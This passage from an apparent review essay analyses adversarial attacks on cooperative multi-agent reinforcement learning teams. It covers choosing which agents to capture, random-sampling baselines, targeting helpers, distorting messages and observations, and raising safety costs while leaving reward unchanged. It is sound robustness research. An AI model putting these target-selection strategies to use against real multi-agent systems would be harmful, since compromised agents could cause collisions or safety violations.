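Li and colleagues also compared predicted damage with the damage measured after training and running the attack. The correlation was 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi, which strongly supports the predictor despite the flaws in its formula. But they don't state whether the sets of agents they compared were all the same size. If sizes varied, part of the correlation would come from larger sets doing more harm, and the figures would overstate how well the predictor ranks sets of the same size. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predictor identifies the worst set, since one extreme case has little effect on the correlation.

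In Battle, the team starts in an 8 × 8 block, and the most damaging agents were on the right side, where they met the enemy more often. In Taxi, the most damaging agents were near the centre of the map, where most ride requests occur. The agents that normally contribute the most reward were therefore the most harmful to lose.

This explains why the number of connections did not reliably identify the most damaging agents. In Battle, agents in the middle of the crowd can see the most teammates but do less of the fighting, and eight agents chosen by degree centrality did slightly less damage than eight chosen at random (305 against 298). In Taxi with 50 agents and 16 attackers, degree centrality was the best of the older methods, probably because agents at the centre of the map have the most neighbours and the centre also has the most passengers. The rule of attacking the best-connected nodes,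 which worked on the Internet map in the first section, depends on connections being what the system needs most.

A captured agent also harmed some teammates more than others. In Battle, it mainly harmed agents in the same row, which Li and colleagues attribute to the captured agent leading its allies in the wrong direction. In Taxi, it harmed agents to its left, because the captured taxi blocked their way to the busy centre. The published formula doesn't predict these patterns, because it includes the number of captured agents but not their positions. The software may use more information than the formula.

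These maps show each agent's importance at the start of the episode. All the agents in a team run the same policy, so an agent is critical because of its position, which can change. A taxi that starts in the centre can drive away, but the fixed-set adversary must keep it in its set. A state-dependent adversary could switch to whichever taxi had taken its place.

### What random sampling can find

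An obvious alternative to a predictor is to draw sets at random, attack each one and keep the worst result. In the first section's example, where one set among 1,140 is far worse than the rest, the chance of finding it in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − 1/1,140)ⁿ

This chance reaches 95% only after about 3,414 draws, three times as many as testing every set once. At one hour per draw, that takes more than 20 weeks. A tester who never repeats a set needs 1,083 draws for the same chance, almost as many as testing them all.

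Sampling works much better if the tester will accept a very damaging set instead of the most damaging one. 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 5% of sets, however large the team is. Whether this is enough depends on how much worse the worst sets are than the rest of that 5%.

They could be much worse. Suppose that the Battle team collapses only if the adversary captures all eight agents in the column nearest the enemy. If the adversary picks at random from the team's 64 agents, about one set of 32 in 420 includes the whole column, but only one set of eight in 4.4 billion does.

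Li and colleagues' results include examples of both kinds. The score of −930 is 777 points below the random average, about 29 times the spread of the random sets, so no realistic number of draws would have reached it. But in Battle with eight attackers, the random sets varied widely. If most of that variation came from which agents were drawn, the lower-scoring of two random sets would average about 255, below the best new method's 282. Training with two random sets would take about 2.8 hours, compared with 2.4 for the new method, including the hour for its predictor.

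The same applies to Vicsek with 400 agents and 200 attackers, where reinforcement learning took almost ten hours, long enough to attack nearly five random sets. On the same assumption, the most damaging of five would score about −252, slightly worse for the flock than either new method's set. Averaging over random sets therefore makes the baseline look weaker than it is. A fixed-set score is a minimum, so a fairer baseline would spend the same computing time on random sets and report the most damaging one.

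### Following the agents that help

Several recent studies also choose their targets carefully but let them change during the episode. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe that when one agent is attacked, its teammates often adjust to help it, for example by healing it or moving to protect it in a simulated battle. A team trained against attacks on single agents can come to rely on this help.

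The Wolfpack attack aims to stop teammates from helping an agent that is under attack. It first disrupts one agent, chosen uniformly at random. Over the next few steps, it attacks the teammates whose preferences between actions would change the most in response to the first attack. It also uses a learned model of the system to favour moments when the whole sequence should do the most damage. Lee and colleagues report that existing robust training methods are highly vulnerable to it.

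This adversary chooses its first victim at random, but its later choices depend on the state because it targets the agents that come to help. Targeting helpers takes account of how particular agents depend on each other, which the predictor of Li and colleagues leaves out. A fixed-set adversary could do the same only if the same agents always came to help. In a moving battle the nearest helper keeps changing, so a set chosen at the start could soon include the wrong agents.

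### Choosing messages and observations

Other attackers can distort only what agents receive. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attacker that alters some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. The attacker knows the agents' neural networks, so it can calculate which messages most influence the victim's decision. It uses the same measure to choose which agent to attack and when.

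To isolate the effect of how messages were chosen, Standen and colleagues compared attacks on these top-ranked messages with attacks on randomly picked ones, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. They tested 30 scenarios, combining five simulated environments, two ways for agents to communicate and three attack rates. In 29 of them, attacking the top-ranked messages did more damage than attacking random ones, or about the same.

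In one version of a hunting game, with attacks on about three-quarters of the steps, ranking lowered the team's score from 20.8 to 17.1, compared with 35.6 without an attack. In the larger of two traffic games, with up to 20 vehicles, random choice often did slightly more damage. For example, with attacks on half the steps, choosing messages at random lowered the score from −28 to −228, while ranking them lowered it to −218.

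In that traffic game, the aim of the distortion affected the score far more than the choice of messages to distort. An attack that only pushed the victim away from its preferred action left the score at about −31, while one that pushed it towards the action it rated worst lowered the score below −150 at every attack rate. Ranking the messages never changed the score by more than about 11 points. A tester with limited time would have learned more there by improving the harmful action than by choosing which messages to distort.

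In a navigation game, attacks on about a quarter of the steps helped the team, raising its score from 1.56 to around 2, whether or not the attacker ranked the messages. Standen and colleagues recognize that this contradicts their assumption that the agents were well trained. If a policy is far from optimal, disrupting it can improve the score, and changing the most influential message may not do the most harm.

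Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker much less information. The attacker saw the agents' observations but not their policies, actions or rewards. It learned to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then targeted the agents that were easiest to predict. Andam et al. reason that these agents hold information the whole team shares, so distorting their observations should disrupt cooperation most.

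Andam and colleagues tested this rule by applying the same type of distortion to the same number of agents, chosen either by the rule or at random. On average, choosing by the rule lowered the return more than choosing at random, by an additional 11.5% of its normal value in a food-gathering game, 6.18% in a simulated warehouse and 6.28% in StarCraft battles. The largest additional drop was about 57%, in a food-gathering task with two of three agents under attack. But a team of three has only three possible pairs, so a tester could have tried them all.

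In some settings, choosing the targets did little more damage than picking them at random, and the number of targets had no consistent effect on the difference. In two warehouse tasks with four robots, the two methods differed by only a few points at the weakest distortion, and random choice sometimes did better. Stronger distortions mostly increased the benefit of choosing, which was larger with three robots under attack than with two. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents, choosing three targets added between 4 and 10 points of damage. Choosing seven added 14 points at the weakest distortion, but random choice did about as well or slightly better at the two stronger ones.

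Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, select the compromised agents at random so that a lucky or biased choice can't inflate the measured effect of their attack. This is sensible for comparing attack methods, but the results describe a typical set of agents. An adversary that could choose which agents to compromise might do more damage.

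Zhu and colleagues study teams that must keep a separate safety cost, such as a penalty for collisions, below a limit while earning reward. The attacker distorts what the compromised agents observe and coordinates the actions it wants them to take, assuming that healthy teammates will try to compensate. They prove an upper bound on the added safety cost. This bound grows in proportion to the size of the distortion and with the square of the number of compromised agents, so going from two compromised agents to four quadruples it. The actual cost may grow more slowly than the bound.

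They also define a measure of how far the agents' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Two drones that each drift one metre towards the other may collide, although neither would hit anything by drifting alone. A ranking of agents by individual damage would miss such a pair, for the same reason it fails in the two-gate example.

Their attack raised safety costs substantially while leaving the team's reward close to normal. A test that records only the return, as Li and colleagues' does, could give a good score to a team whose agents broke their safety limits. A search for the agents whose capture lowers the return most might also miss those whose capture raises safety costs most.
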